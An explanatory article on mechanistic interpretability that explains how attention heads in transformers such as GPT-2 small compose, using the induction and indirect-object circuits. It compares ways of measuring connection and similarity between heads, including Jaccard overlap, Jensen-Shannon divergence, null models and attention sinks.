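# Measuring Connections Between Attention Heads in Transformers

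## What an attention head matches, reads and writes

In a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, attention heads are the parts that move information from one place in a text to another. Even a small model has more than a hundred heads. The behaviours that researchers have traced in detail tend to depend on several heads acting in sequence. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which algorithms a trained network's weights carry out, therefore need a way to tell which heads work together. Some measures of connection compare what two heads match, by checking whether they link the same words in a text or respond to the same features. Others test whether one head writes information that a later head reads. Both kinds use algebra that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues worked out for one- and two-layer models in *A Mathematical Framework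 for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

Researchers usually study GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers of 12 heads each, 144 in all. The label L4H11 means head 11 of layer 4, counting both from zero.

### The residual stream

The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. For each position, it looks up a vector of d = 768 numbers for the token and adds a vector for the position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. In each layer, the attention heads add their outputs to the stream, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds its own. The MLP is a block of neurons that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into one number per vocabulary token, called the token's logit. The higher the logit, the higher the probability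 the model assigns to that token coming next.

Layers only add to the stream, so the vector that reaches layer 7 is an exact sum of the token vector, the position vector and every output from layers 0 to 6. A connection between two heads has a precise meaning because an early head's output is a separate term in this sum, and a later head's weight matrices act on each term separately. A later component can still cancel a term by adding its negative. Layer normalisation complicates this slightly by rescaling the stream vector before each layer reads it. Elhage and colleagues leave it out of the algebra on the grounds that the neighbouring weights can absorb all of it except a variable scaling factor.

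### One head, step by step

A head in GPT-2 small has a width of 64 and four weight matrices. W_Q, W_K and W_V each have 64 rows and 768 columns, and W_O has 768 rows and 64 columns. The stream vector at position i is a column vector, x_i.

1. It computes a query q_i = W_Q x_i and a key k_i = W_K x_i at every position, each a vector of 64 numbers.
2. For each position i and each position j up to and including i, it takes the dot product of query and key and divides by the square root of 64. The result is the score, q_i^T k_j / 8. Later positions get no score, since the model must predict them.
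3. The softmax function turns the scores of position i into weights: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights A_ij are positive and sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern.
4. It computes a value v_j = W_V x_j at every position and averages the values with those weights, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
5. It multiplies the average by W_O and adds the resulting 768 numbers to the stream at position i.

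Suppose a head attending from the last position of a sentence scores "Mary" at 2, "John" at 2 and "store" at 0, and that all other tokens get negligible weight. Since e² is about 7.39, the softmax weights are about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, so the head writes mostly an even blend of the two names.

Substituting out intermediate quantities such as queries and keys leaves two matrices that describe the whole head. The score becomes x_i^T W_QK x_j / 8, with W_QK = W_Q^T W_K. The output becomes Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, with W_OV = W_O W_V. (Papers that store the factors transposed write the same QK matrix as W_Q W_K^T.) The products are preferable because the individual entries of W_Q and W_K depend partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Rotating the 64 internal coordinates of both matrices together changes those entries but leaves W_QK and every score the same.

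Both products are 768-by-768 matrices, but their rank is at most 64 because everything passes through the head's 64 internal numbers. A head can therefore write to at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, and each of its three reading matrices can read from at most 64. Elhage and colleagues point out that two heads can easily use separate parts of the stream and never interact.

The QK matrix determines which positions a head attends to, and the OV matrix determines what information it moves from them. Neither matrix constrains the other, so two heads with the same attention pattern may write entirely different information.

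### How an earlier head changes a later one

All twelve heads in a layer take the same stream vectors as input, and the model adds up their outputs only after the whole layer has finished. Heads in the same layer, such as L4H7 and L4H11, therefore run in parallel and can't receive anything from each other. A head can only influence heads in later layers. GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of layers with 144 head pairs each, which gives 9,504 candidate connections.

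Take an earlier head a and a later head b. At position i head a adds W_OV^a u_i to the stream, where u_i is the average of the stream vectors it attended to from there. Call the rest of the stream y_i, so that x_i = y_i + W_OV^a u_i. Putting this sum into the formulas for head b produces a separate term for each route, which Elhage and colleagues call the three kinds of composition:

- Q-composition, through b's queries: (W_OV^a u_i)^T W_QK^b y_j is part of b's score.
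- K-composition, through b's keys: y_i^T W_QK^b (W_OV^a u_j) is part of b's score.
- V-composition, through b's values: W_OV^b (W_OV^a u_j) is part of what b moves from position j.

The score also has a term with a's output on both sides, which is zero whenever W_QK^b W_OV^a or its query-side counterpart is zero. Q- and K-composition change which positions head b attends to. V-composition changes the content b moves but not its attention pattern, so the pair behaves like a single head with the OV matrix W_OV^b W_OV^a. In the invented example above, an earlier head's output could, through Q-composition, change the query at the last position so that John's score falls from 2 to 0. The weights would become 0.79 for "Mary" and 0.11 each for "John" and "store", and the head would then write mostly Mary.

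The matrix products in these terms depend on the weights alone, and composition scores, which come up again later, measure their size.

### Circuits and ablation

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats the model as a graph, with heads and other components as nodes and their interactions as edges. It defines a circuit as the part of that graph responsible for a particular behaviour.

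Researchers usually test such a claim by ablation, which means removing a component's output and seeing what the model loses. The crudest form sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant, so they instead replaced the output with its mean over a set of comparable sentences. Mean ablation removes information that varies between those sentences, such as which name a head is passing on, but keeps information that stays fixed, such as the fact that the head is passing on a name.

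Two circuits have become the standard test cases for measures of connection between heads, because researchers had already used other methods to find which heads in them feed into which others.

### The induction circuit

Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later. B is then a reasonable prediction for the next token. Elhage and colleagues found that two-layer models without MLPs make this prediction using a pair of heads.

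A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it, so at the position of B, which follows A, it writes information about A. When A recurs, an induction head in the second layer forms a query from A. This query best matches the key at B's position, because the stream there now contains information about the earlier A. The induction head attends to B and copies it, which raises B's logit. This is K-composition in the notation above. At the position of B, u_j is close to the stream vector of the preceding token, so the term y_i^T W_QK^b (W_OV^a u_j) is large exactly when the current token equals the one before position j.

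A one-layer model cannot run this procedure because it has no earlier head to shift the keys. To test the account, Elhage and colleagues fed the two-layer model a string of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics do not help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then built on this finding to define induction heads without inspecting weights. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raises that following token's logit (copying).

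Olsson and colleagues also made the much broader proposal that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to predict later tokens better than early ones. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models but correlational for large ones. Results from newer models fit the narrower claim. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing all induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on synthetic sequences and badly damaged the performance of a 3-billion-parameter model. Zeroing is the cruder method, but zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

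The best-known previous-token head in GPT-2 small is L4H11. Wang and colleagues found that L4H11 and L2H2 attend to the preceding token more than any other heads on random text, and that L5H5 and L6H9 rank among the top five heads for induction. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026), an unrelated single-author study, identified L4H11 from the weights alone, finding that it has the highest K-composition score of all earlier heads into each of the model's five induction heads.

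### The indirect-object circuit

In the other test case, the model has to complete a sentence with the right name out of two. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Wang and colleagues measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. Across 100,000 such sentences, this difference averaged 3.56 for GPT-2 small, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

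Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output with path patching. They replaced one head's output along one route with its output on a matching sentence containing three unrelated names, then measured how far the logit difference fell. Three late heads, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, which they called name movers, raised Mary's logit directly. These heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on Mary from the final position, and their OV matrices copy names. When a name was passed through one of these matrices, its logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

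Tracing back from the name movers' queries turned up four S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John), which steer the name movers away from John. They attend from the final position to the second "John", and patching all four moved the name movers' attention back towards the first "John". The values of the S-inhibition heads depended on two kinds of heads active at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend from there to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the word after it, "went", with help from previous-token heads. The induction circuit is therefore part of this circuit too, but here its output indicates that John is a repeat and where he first appeared.

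| Class | Heads in GPT-2 small | Attends from → to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | "went" → first "John" | Records that John came before |
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L3H0, and less sharply L0H10 | second "John" → first "John" | Signals the repeat |
| Induction | L5H5, L6H9, and less sharply L5H8, L5H9 | second "John" → "went" | Signals the repeat by another route |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | final token → second "John" | Turns name movers away from John |
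| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | final token → "Mary" | Raises Mary's logit |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | final token → "Mary" | Lowers Mary's logit |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | varies | Mostly replaces ablated name movers |

Name movers and negative name movers attend to the same names but write in opposite directions, so heads with matching attention patterns can have opposite effects.

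The circuit contains all three kinds of composition, and *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) uses it for an example of each: previous-token heads to induction heads for keys, duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition heads for values, and S-inhibition heads to name movers for queries. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task, partly because the model fails on some prompts. The model's accuracy was 79.7% in that paper's own run.

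There is some doubt about which heads belong on the list of 26. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, the logit difference was only 0.46 below the full model's, so the circuit keeps 87% of the performance. But a smaller version without the backup and negative heads fell short by only 0.1, so this test is not enough to settle which heads belong. Ablating all three name movers reduced the full model's performance by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. When the researchers searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the whole effect. They left the MLPs out of the analysis, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

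Which heads belong to a class is also slightly uncertain. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) identified the duplicate-token heads again and replaced L0H10 with L0H5, which scored highest on their test.

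## What it can mean for two heads to be connected

In the indirect-object circuit, the three name movers attend to the same name, the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend, and the backup heads matter mainly once an ablation has removed the name movers. A diagram could show each of these relations as a line between two heads, but the lines would mean different things. Researchers use "connection" and similar words for at least five relations:

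- Pattern overlap: the two heads attend strongly between the same positions or tokens.
- Co-activation: the two heads are active on the same texts, whatever they attend to there.
- Potential connection: the later head's weights can read something that the earlier head's weights can write.
- Used connection: on a particular text, information from the earlier head changes the later head's queries, keys or values.
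- Removal effect: ablating one head changes what the other head does.

| Relation | Direction | Depends on the text? | What would refute it | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern overlap | None | Yes | The heads attend between different positions across varied texts | Which heads might do the same job? |
| Co-activation | None | Yes, and it takes many texts to measure | One head's activity does not help to predict the other's | Which heads might form a group or share an input? |
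| Potential connection | Earlier to later | No | The later head's reading matrices all give zero when multiplied by the earlier head's OV matrix | Which routes could a circuit use? |
| Used connection | Earlier to later | Yes | Swapping what the earlier head sends along the route leaves the later head unchanged | Which routes does the model use on this text? |
| Removal effect | Earlier to later for a head's output, none for its importance | Yes | Removing one head changes neither the other's output nor its importance | Which heads can make up for the loss of others? |

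### An eight-token example

In the sequence A B C D A B C D, four distinct tokens repeat once across positions 1 to 8. The pair (5,2) means that position 5, the query, attends strongly to position 2, the key. An idealised previous-token head has seven such pairs: (2,1), (3,2), (4,3), (5,4), (6,5), (7,6) and (8,7). An idealised induction head has four: (5,2), (6,3), (7,4) and (8,5).

The two heads have no pair in common, so their pattern overlap is zero, but the induction head uses the previous-token head's output. Through its pair (2,1), the previous-token head writes at position 2 that the preceding token was A. When A appears again at position 5, the induction head's query matches that information, which produces the pair (5,2). In the same way, (6,3) depends on (3,2), (7,4) on (4,3), and (8,5) on (5,4).

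K- and V-composition generally produce this mismatch. The earlier head attends from position j to position k and writes its output at j, so its pair is (j,k). The later head attends from position i to j, so its pair is (i,j). The pairs are identical only if i, j and k are the same position. In Q-composition, the earlier head writes at the position the later head attends from, so the pairs share their first position, but the second can differ. For example, an S-inhibition head attends from the final token to the second "John", while the name mover it influences attends from the final token to "Mary".

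Two induction heads in the same layer, such as L5H5 and L5H9 in GPT-2 small, share all four pairs in their idealised form, so their overlap is perfect. But neither can receive the other's output, because they are in the same layer. Similar attention is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for one head to communicate with another.

Elhage and colleagues found that when a real induction head finds no match, it attends to the first token and does nothing. In the example, this would add (2,1), (3,1) and (4,1) to the induction head's list, and (2,1) is also on the previous-token head's list. Every head also has the pair (1,1), since position 1 can only attend to itself. These overlaps don't reflect what the heads do. One remedy is to multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector at the attended position, as Elhage and colleagues do in some of their diagrams, because value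 vectors are small at the positions where heads attend by default.

The example also shows the difference between a potential connection and a used one. The induction head relies on only four of the previous-token head's seven pairs, because no later query matches what the previous-token head writes at positions 6, 7 and 8. On a text of eight different tokens, both heads would have the same weights and the previous-token head would have the same seven pairs, but nothing it wrote would help the induction head find a match. The potential connection would still exist, but the model would not use it to direct attention.

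### From weights to use

A potential connection is hard to rule out because trained weights rarely multiply to exactly zero. Researchers usually test whether the product is larger than expected by chance, but a low score is weak evidence that two heads are unconnected. Merullo and colleagues found that head pairs known from earlier work to interact, such as L3H0 and L7H9, did not reliably have higher composition scores than random heads. The two heads may communicate through only one or two of 64 dimensions, and a score for the whole matrix can miss this.

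Conversely, a high score doesn't show that two heads exchange anything on a given input. Wang therefore describes his map of GPT-2 small as charting "potential connectivity, not traffic".

Researchers have to run the model and intervene on it, as in path patching, to establish a used connection. Wang and colleagues count a route as direct if it passes through no other attention head, even if it goes through MLPs. The matrix products cover only the route straight through the residual stream. An earlier head could therefore influence a later one through an MLP even if all the products for that pair were zero, so a used connection in the path-patching sense doesn't require a potential connection in the weights.

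### Similar or not, connected or not

All four combinations of similarity and connection occur in real models:

| | Connected | Not connected |
|---|---|---|
| Similar attention | Name movers and related heads in later layers (potential connection only) | L9H6 and L9H9, two name movers in one layer |
| Different attention | L7H9 and L9H9, an S-inhibition head and a name mover | An induction head in a two-layer model and most of the first-layer heads |

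The evidence is weakest for the top-left cell. Name movers and negative name movers attend to the same name, and Yamagiwa and colleagues found large overlaps between the directions some heads in this family write to and the directions others read with their queries. A later head could therefore take information from an earlier one, but the overlaps don't show that this happens on any sentence.

The bottom-right example comes from Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model. The only significant composition they reported was K-composition between one first-layer head and the induction heads. The other first-layer heads can't have an induction pattern, which takes two layers, and they didn't noticeably feed the induction heads. Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in the code behind their composition diagram and published a corrected version, so the exact scores in the original diagram are unreliable.

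The same distinction affects which heads appear in a diagram of the whole model. Yamagiwa and colleagues drew the top 20 edges in GPT-2 small according to linear CKA and Procrustes similarity, two standard measures of how similar two sets of vectors are. The heads in these diagrams were concentrated in late layers and densely linked, and the diagrams missed relationships involving early heads. Their own measure, the projection kernel, scores how far the set of directions one head reads or writes overlaps with another head's set, and ignores how strongly each head uses them. It gave large scores when they compared what previous-token heads write with what induction heads read through their keys.

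### When removing one head changes another

The backup heads, which mostly make up for ablated name movers, are the best-known example of a removal effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that ablating the eight backups along with the three name movers did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

Whether this relation has a direction depends on what we measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ablating either head a or head b alone lowers the logit difference by 0.1, and ablating both lowers it by 1.0. After a is ablated, ablating b lowers the logit difference by a further 0.9 instead of 0.1, and the same is true with a and b swapped. The extra 0.8 has no direction because it is the same in either order. A change in b's attention or output does have a direction, because ablating another head can cause it only if that head is in an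 earlier layer.

Two of the backups, L9H0 and L9H7, show why these are worth distinguishing. Two of the name movers are in the same layer as these backups, and the third, L10H0, is in the next layer. Removing the name movers therefore can't change anything that L9H0 and L9H7 read or write. If these two heads become more important after the ablation, the cause must be later in the model. Later heads might respond differently, or layer normalisation might scale up what remains in the residual stream once a large term is gone.

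Gong and colleagues tested whether this rescaling could explain the backup effect in general. When they held the normalisation fixed, the signal from the backups became sharper, which suggests the effect isn't just an artefact of rescaling.

Another concern is that removing any important heads would disturb the model enough to produce effects like these. To check, Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much their ablation effect grew after the name movers were removed. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time. When they instead removed 16 other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers in depth and in the damage they caused, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly below the 50% expected from chance. The effect therefore seems to depend on which heads are missing.

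Two heads may have a strong removal effect even though no test on the intact model would link them. Gong and colleagues proved that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head if we look only at each head's activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone.

### What similarity is good for

Similarity is still useful evidence, though it doesn't show that two heads communicate. Two heads with the same attention pattern may be redundant, and researchers can check whether their OV matrices also do the same thing. Similarity also helps researchers sort heads into classes by function, such as induction heads or duplicate-token heads.

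A correlation between two heads can also come from a common source. The name movers L9H6 and L9H9 both depend on the S-inhibition heads for their queries. When the S-inhibition signal is weak on some sentences, both will attend more to "John" on those sentences, so their behaviour will be correlated even though neither affects the other. Such a correlation is a good reason to look for an earlier head that feeds both.

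Co-activation has the same ambiguity. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, counts a head as active on a text when its largest attention weight is above its usual level, so two heads can be active together while attending to different tokens. Xu lists three possible explanations for a cluster of such heads, which clustering alone can't distinguish. The heads may jointly carry out a function, they may respond to the same upstream source while contributing little, or they may all add a similar bias that the rest of the network cancels.

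His clearest cluster consists of five heads in layer 0 of OLMo 1B, a model with about a billion parameters. All ten pairs in the cluster had positive couplings. Ablating the five together raised the model's loss about three times as much as ablating random sets of layer-0 heads did on average. The group appears to matter for the model's predictions, but none of its heads can receive another's output because they are all in the same layer.

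Some recent work describes graphs of similar heads in terms of communication. In *Looking Inside LLMs*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) record each head's query vectors while a model answers a set of questions and average them over the tokens of each answer. They measure how strongly each pair of heads varies together across questions and keep the strongest pairs as edges of an undirected graph. Tighter local clusters and shorter paths, relative to random graphs, were associated with better reasoning performance, both across models and across training checkpoints of one model.

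An edge in Huang and colleagues' graph means that two heads' queries vary together. All heads in a layer compute their queries from the same stream vectors, so we should expect their queries to correlate somewhat even if the heads never influence each other. A path may also run between heads in one layer, or from a later layer back to an earlier one, and information can't travel along either within a single pass through the model. The short paths therefore don't imply efficient global communication, although Huang and colleagues interpret them that way. The graph does seem useful for identifying which heads matter. When Huang and colleagues used it to decide how heavily to prune different heads and layers, the pruned models did better than those from competing methods, with up to 20% lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Wikipedia text.

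Huang and colleagues take the term "functional connectivity" from neuroscience, where it does not imply causation. *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* defines it as statistical dependence between two neural systems, and uses "effective connectivity" for the influence of one system on another. *Connectivity Analysis in EEG Data* also lists structural connectivity, the physical fibre pathways between brain regions. In these terms, co-activation between heads is functional, a potential connection is roughly structural, and a used connection is effective. The analogy between transformer weights and nerve fibres is looser, since almost every earlier head has some route to every later one.

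## Counting shared attention patterns and token sets

The most direct way to measure pattern overlap is to list the places where each head attends strongly and count how many of them two heads have in common:

1. Choose some texts, run the model on them and record every head's attention pattern.
2. For each head, keep the query-key pairs with a weight above a threshold, such as 0.3. The alternative is to keep each head's m strongest pairs, which gives all heads lists of equal length.
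3. Intersect the lists of every two heads.
4. Convert each intersection into a score.
5. Draw an edge between two heads if their score is above a cut-off.

The edges have no direction and can join heads in the same layer, but the procedure takes little compute and works for any model whose attention weights researchers can record.

### Three ways to score the overlap

If S_a and S_b are the two heads' lists of strong pairs, the raw count of shared pairs is |S_a ∩ S_b|. This count is easy to interpret but depends on how long the lists are. A head with 1,000 strong pairs will tend to share more pairs with any other head than a head with 50 will.

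The Jaccard index divides the number of shared pairs by the number of distinct pairs across both lists: J = |S_a ∩ S_b| / |S_a ∪ S_b|. Two lists of 200 pairs with 100 in common contain 300 distinct pairs, so J = 100/300 = 0.33. The index runs from 0 to 1 but can reach 1 only if the lists are equally long. If one head's 50 pairs all appear among another head's 200, J is only 0.25. With a threshold of 0.3, weights of 0.31 and 0.95 contribute equally to both the shared-pair count and the index, and a weight of 0.29 contributes nothing.

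Jensen-Shannon divergence needs no threshold. Take the two heads' attention weights from one query position, p and q, and their average, m = (p + q)/2. Then

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ_j p_j log(p_j / m_j) + ½ Σ_j q_j log(q_j / m_j).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 if the two heads attend identically and log 2, or about 0.69, if they attend to entirely different tokens. Its square root is the Jensen-Shannon distance, although some papers use "distance" for the divergence itself. Researchers usually add up or average the divergence over many query positions, so the result doesn't show where the heads agree. An average of 0.35 can mean that the heads agree completely at half of the positions and not at all at the rest, or that at every position they put half their attention on the same token and the other half on different ones.

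None of these scores involves the OV matrix, so a name mover and a negative name mover can look nearly identical.

### Positions in a text and words in the vocabulary

The pairs of positions that heads share are specific to one text. Researchers can also use each head's weights to identify the set of tokens it would match in any text.

One method uses a head's QK matrix to score every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. For a query token s and a key token t with embedding vectors e_s and e_t, the score is e_s^T W_QK e_t. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion scores per head, and we keep only the highest-scoring pairs. For L1H5 in GPT-2 small, "red" scores highly with "green" and "blue" but not with itself. Two heads overlap if the same token pairs score near the top for both.

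The method works best in early layers, where the residual stream is still close to the token vectors. Even for L1H5, the calculation has to include what the first MLP adds to each embedding. The method fails for induction heads, whose keys depend on an earlier head's output. Two induction heads can therefore attend between every one of the same pairs of positions in a repeated text even if their lists share no word pairs.

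Yamagiwa and colleagues instead produce a list of single tokens. They take each token's vector from the unembedding matrix, subtract the average vector, scale the result to length 1 and project it onto the 64-dimensional subspace that a head writes to or reads from. The length of the projection is the token's score. A score of 1 means the token's vector lies entirely inside the subspace, while a random 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream would give about √(64/768), or 0.29. They use the ten highest-scoring tokens to label what each head writes.

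These lists are short and readable, but separate lists of query and key tokens don't show which query goes with which key. The length of a projection also has no sign, so a head that raises the logits of names can have the same list as a head that lowers them.

Random token lists underestimate how much vocabulary overlap to expect by chance. Two random lists of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would share 0.002 tokens on average, so by this measure even one shared token looks significant. But the vocabulary contains many near-duplicates with similar vectors, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cat" with a leading space. A head that scores one of them highly will probably score the others highly too, so shared tokens come in groups.

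### How much overlap to expect by chance

In a text of 100 tokens where each token can attend to itself and the tokens before it, there are 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 permitted pairs. Suppose two heads have 200 strong pairs each, scattered at random. Each of the first head's pairs has a 200/5,050 chance of also being one of the second head's, so we expect 200 × 200/5,050 = 7.9 shared pairs and a Jaccard index of about 0.02. The standard deviation is about 2.7 pairs, so 10 shared pairs could easily occur by chance, but 20 would be hard to explain that way.

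But real heads don't attend at random. Many attend mostly to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call a token that attracts attention this way an attention sink. The softmax weights must sum to one, so a head that finds no matching token still has to put its weight somewhere.

Suppose both heads attend strongly to the first token from all 100 positions, and each head's other 100 pairs are random. They share the 100 first-token pairs plus about two others. The heads have no content in common, but their Jaccard index is 0.34, and their count of 102 shared pairs is 35 standard deviations above the 7.9 expected by chance.

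Attention to nearby tokens causes a similar problem. If each head instead takes its other 100 pairs from the five tokens before each position, only 480 pairs are available, excluding those that involve the first token. Two random sets of 100 pairs from these 480 will share 100 × 100/480 ≈ 20.8 pairs on average.

A better null model keeps these habits and randomises the rest. We leave each head's first-token pairs where they are. We then move every other pair to a random query position, keeping the distance between query and key the same, and count the overlap again. Repeating this many times gives the overlap to expect from two heads that have these positional habits but don't respond to the same words. The table applies three null models to four invented pairs of heads:

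| Strong pairs of both heads | Shared pairs | Jaccard | Expected if all pairs are random | Expected with first-token pairs kept | Expected with first-token pairs and distances kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 8 | 0.02 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Half on the first token, half scattered | 102 | 0.34 | 8 | 102 | 102 |
| Half on the first token, half nearby | 121 | 0.43 | 8 | 102 | 121 |
| Half on the first token, half nearby and often on the same words | 140 | 0.54 | 8 | 102 | 121 |

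With the fully random null model, the last three rows look like strong connections. With the strictest null model, only the last row does, since 140 is more than five standard deviations above 121.

However, the strictest null model isn't always the right one. Two ideal previous-token heads share all 99 of their pairs, but the null model can't move any of them because each head's set already contains every pair at distance one. It would therefore also predict 99 shared pairs, so the heads' overlap would be no greater than expected even though they do exactly the same thing. That is reasonable if we want to know whether two heads respond to the same content, but it hides the similarity we are looking for if we want to find redundant heads.

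### Thresholds, texts and common words

Small changes in the threshold can reverse a result. Suppose that from some position one head puts 0.55 of its attention on "Mary" and 0.35 on "John", while another head swaps these two values, and both spread the remaining 0.10 in the same way. With a threshold of 0.5, each head keeps one pair, and the Jaccard index is 0. With a threshold of 0.3, each keeps both pairs, and the index is 1. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.02, so the heads are very similar by that measure.

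Real attention patterns can also agree more in their weak entries than in their strong ones. *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (Kong, Jang and Kwak, 2025) studied a design in which each head computes two attention patterns and subtracts a multiple of one from the other. The two patterns were very similar overall but matched noticeably less well on the 5% of tokens with the most attention. Training may have encouraged this, since subtracting two patterns with the same peaks would cancel the peaks. Ordinary heads may differ less, but the result shows that a score for the whole row can't replace a score for the strongest entries.

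The choice of texts matters because many heads act only on certain inputs. On text without repetition, induction heads mostly attend to the first token, so they overlap with every other head that is inactive on that text. On repeated random tokens, induction heads overlap with each other. Sentences from a single template are particularly misleading because if the second name is always the fourth word, a head that attends to names and a head that attends to the fourth word will have the same pairs.

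Frequent words inflate the overlap between heads when researchers add up attention by word instead of by position. If two heads spread their attention evenly over all positions, the 20 words that receive the most attention from each head will be the 20 most frequent words in the texts, so the two lists will match perfectly. Dividing the attention each word receives by its share of the text removes this effect, but the ratios for rare words are noisy.

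### Two early studies of similarity

Researchers compared attention patterns well before most of the work on circuits. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) studied the 144 heads of BERT, a model that can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. They recorded its attention on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens each. For each pair of heads, they summed the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two heads' attention distributions over all tokens. They then placed the heads on a two-dimensional map so that the distances between them matched these sums as closely as possible.

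Heads with similar behaviour formed several clear clusters, and heads in the same layer were often close together. Heads in the same layer can't communicate with each other, so closeness on the map is probably a poor indicator of communication. Clark and colleagues treated the closeness within layers as apparent redundancy and suggested that it might come from a training technique that randomly sets some attention weights to zero.

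Clark and colleagues also found a problem in BERT similar to the first-token problem. A special marker separates the two halves of each input and appears again at the end. In the layers they number 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to this marker, compared with about 1/64 if attention were even. Heads with a specific function seemed to attend to the marker when that function didn't apply. In one head, direct objects attended to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attended to the marker. A gradient-based estimate indicated that, from about the layer where attention to the marker became common, changing it had little effect on BERT's output. They therefore suggested that attending to the marker is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing.

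In the other early study, *Leveraging Redundancy in Attention with Reuse Transformers*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) measured how much attention patterns repeat from layer to layer in two versions of BERT and a vision model. For each query position, they calculated the total variation distance between two heads' attention weights, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. They averaged this distance over positions and subtracted the average from one. The result is the share of attention that the two heads place on the same tokens, so it measures overlap without a threshold.

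A head's score is its highest average similarity to any head in another layer, measured over 10,000 examples. Neighbouring layers were the most similar. In a BERT with 24 layers of 16 heads, the head with the closest match in the previous layer scored about 0.8, the fifth-lowest head scored about 0.6, and the lowest scored under 0.5.

Part of this similarity comes from picking the best of 16 candidates, which raises the score even for unrelated heads. To check whether the architecture alone could explain the similarity, Bhojanapalli and colleagues proved that two heads with random weights should produce very different scores from the same input. They also trained a six-layer BERT on random data. Its layers were less similar to each other than those of a model trained on Wikipedia, whichever kind of text they compared them on. The similarity therefore seems to come from training on real language.

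Even with these controls, we can't tell what the heads have in common. If two heads each put 0.6 of their attention on the separator marker, they score at least 0.6 even if the rest of their attention goes to different tokens. One effect of training on real language could be that heads learn to use the marker as a default.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues used this finding to reduce computation. They built models in which some heads reuse attention weights from the previous layer instead of computing their own, and these models performed about as well as standard ones or better. This shows that many heads don't need their own attention pattern, though the heads that reuse weights still have their own OV matrices.

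### Attention sinks in newer models

Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, measured how far conclusions about similar heads depend on the sink. They begin with three heads' attention, divided between a sink and two other tokens:

| Head | Sink | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| q | 70% | 24% | 6% |
| r | 90% | 2% | 8% |

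Apart from the sink, p and q both divide their attention four to one, while r divides it one to four. But p and r give the sink the same weight. With the sink included, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.032 between p and q and 0.019 between p and r, so r looks closer to p. If we drop the sink and rescale the other weights to sum to one, the divergences become 0 and 0.193, and q is closer. The ranking also reverses under cosine similarity and Euclidean distance.

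To see how often this happens, Papamichalis and Ruane drew 50,000 groups of three heads from each of ten models and checked which of two heads was closer to the third. Dropping the sink changed the answer in 31% to 47% of cases for the nine language models, depending on the model and the measure. If the results with and without the sink were unrelated, they would disagree half the time. For GPT-2 small, where the first token received 68% of the attention they measured, the answer changed in 35% to 38% of cases.

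They also applied a standard clustering algorithm to Clark and colleagues' measure. The clusters with and without the sink agreed little more than expected by chance, scoring between 0.01 and 0.05 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With the sink included, one cluster closely matched a set of 68 heads that attend to the separator marker, with a Jaccard index of about 0.9. Without the sink, the Jaccard index fell to 0.48, hardly better than the 0.47 from putting all 144 heads in one cluster. Many heads do attend to the marker, as Clark and colleagues reported, but this is weak evidence about whether those heads respond to the same words.

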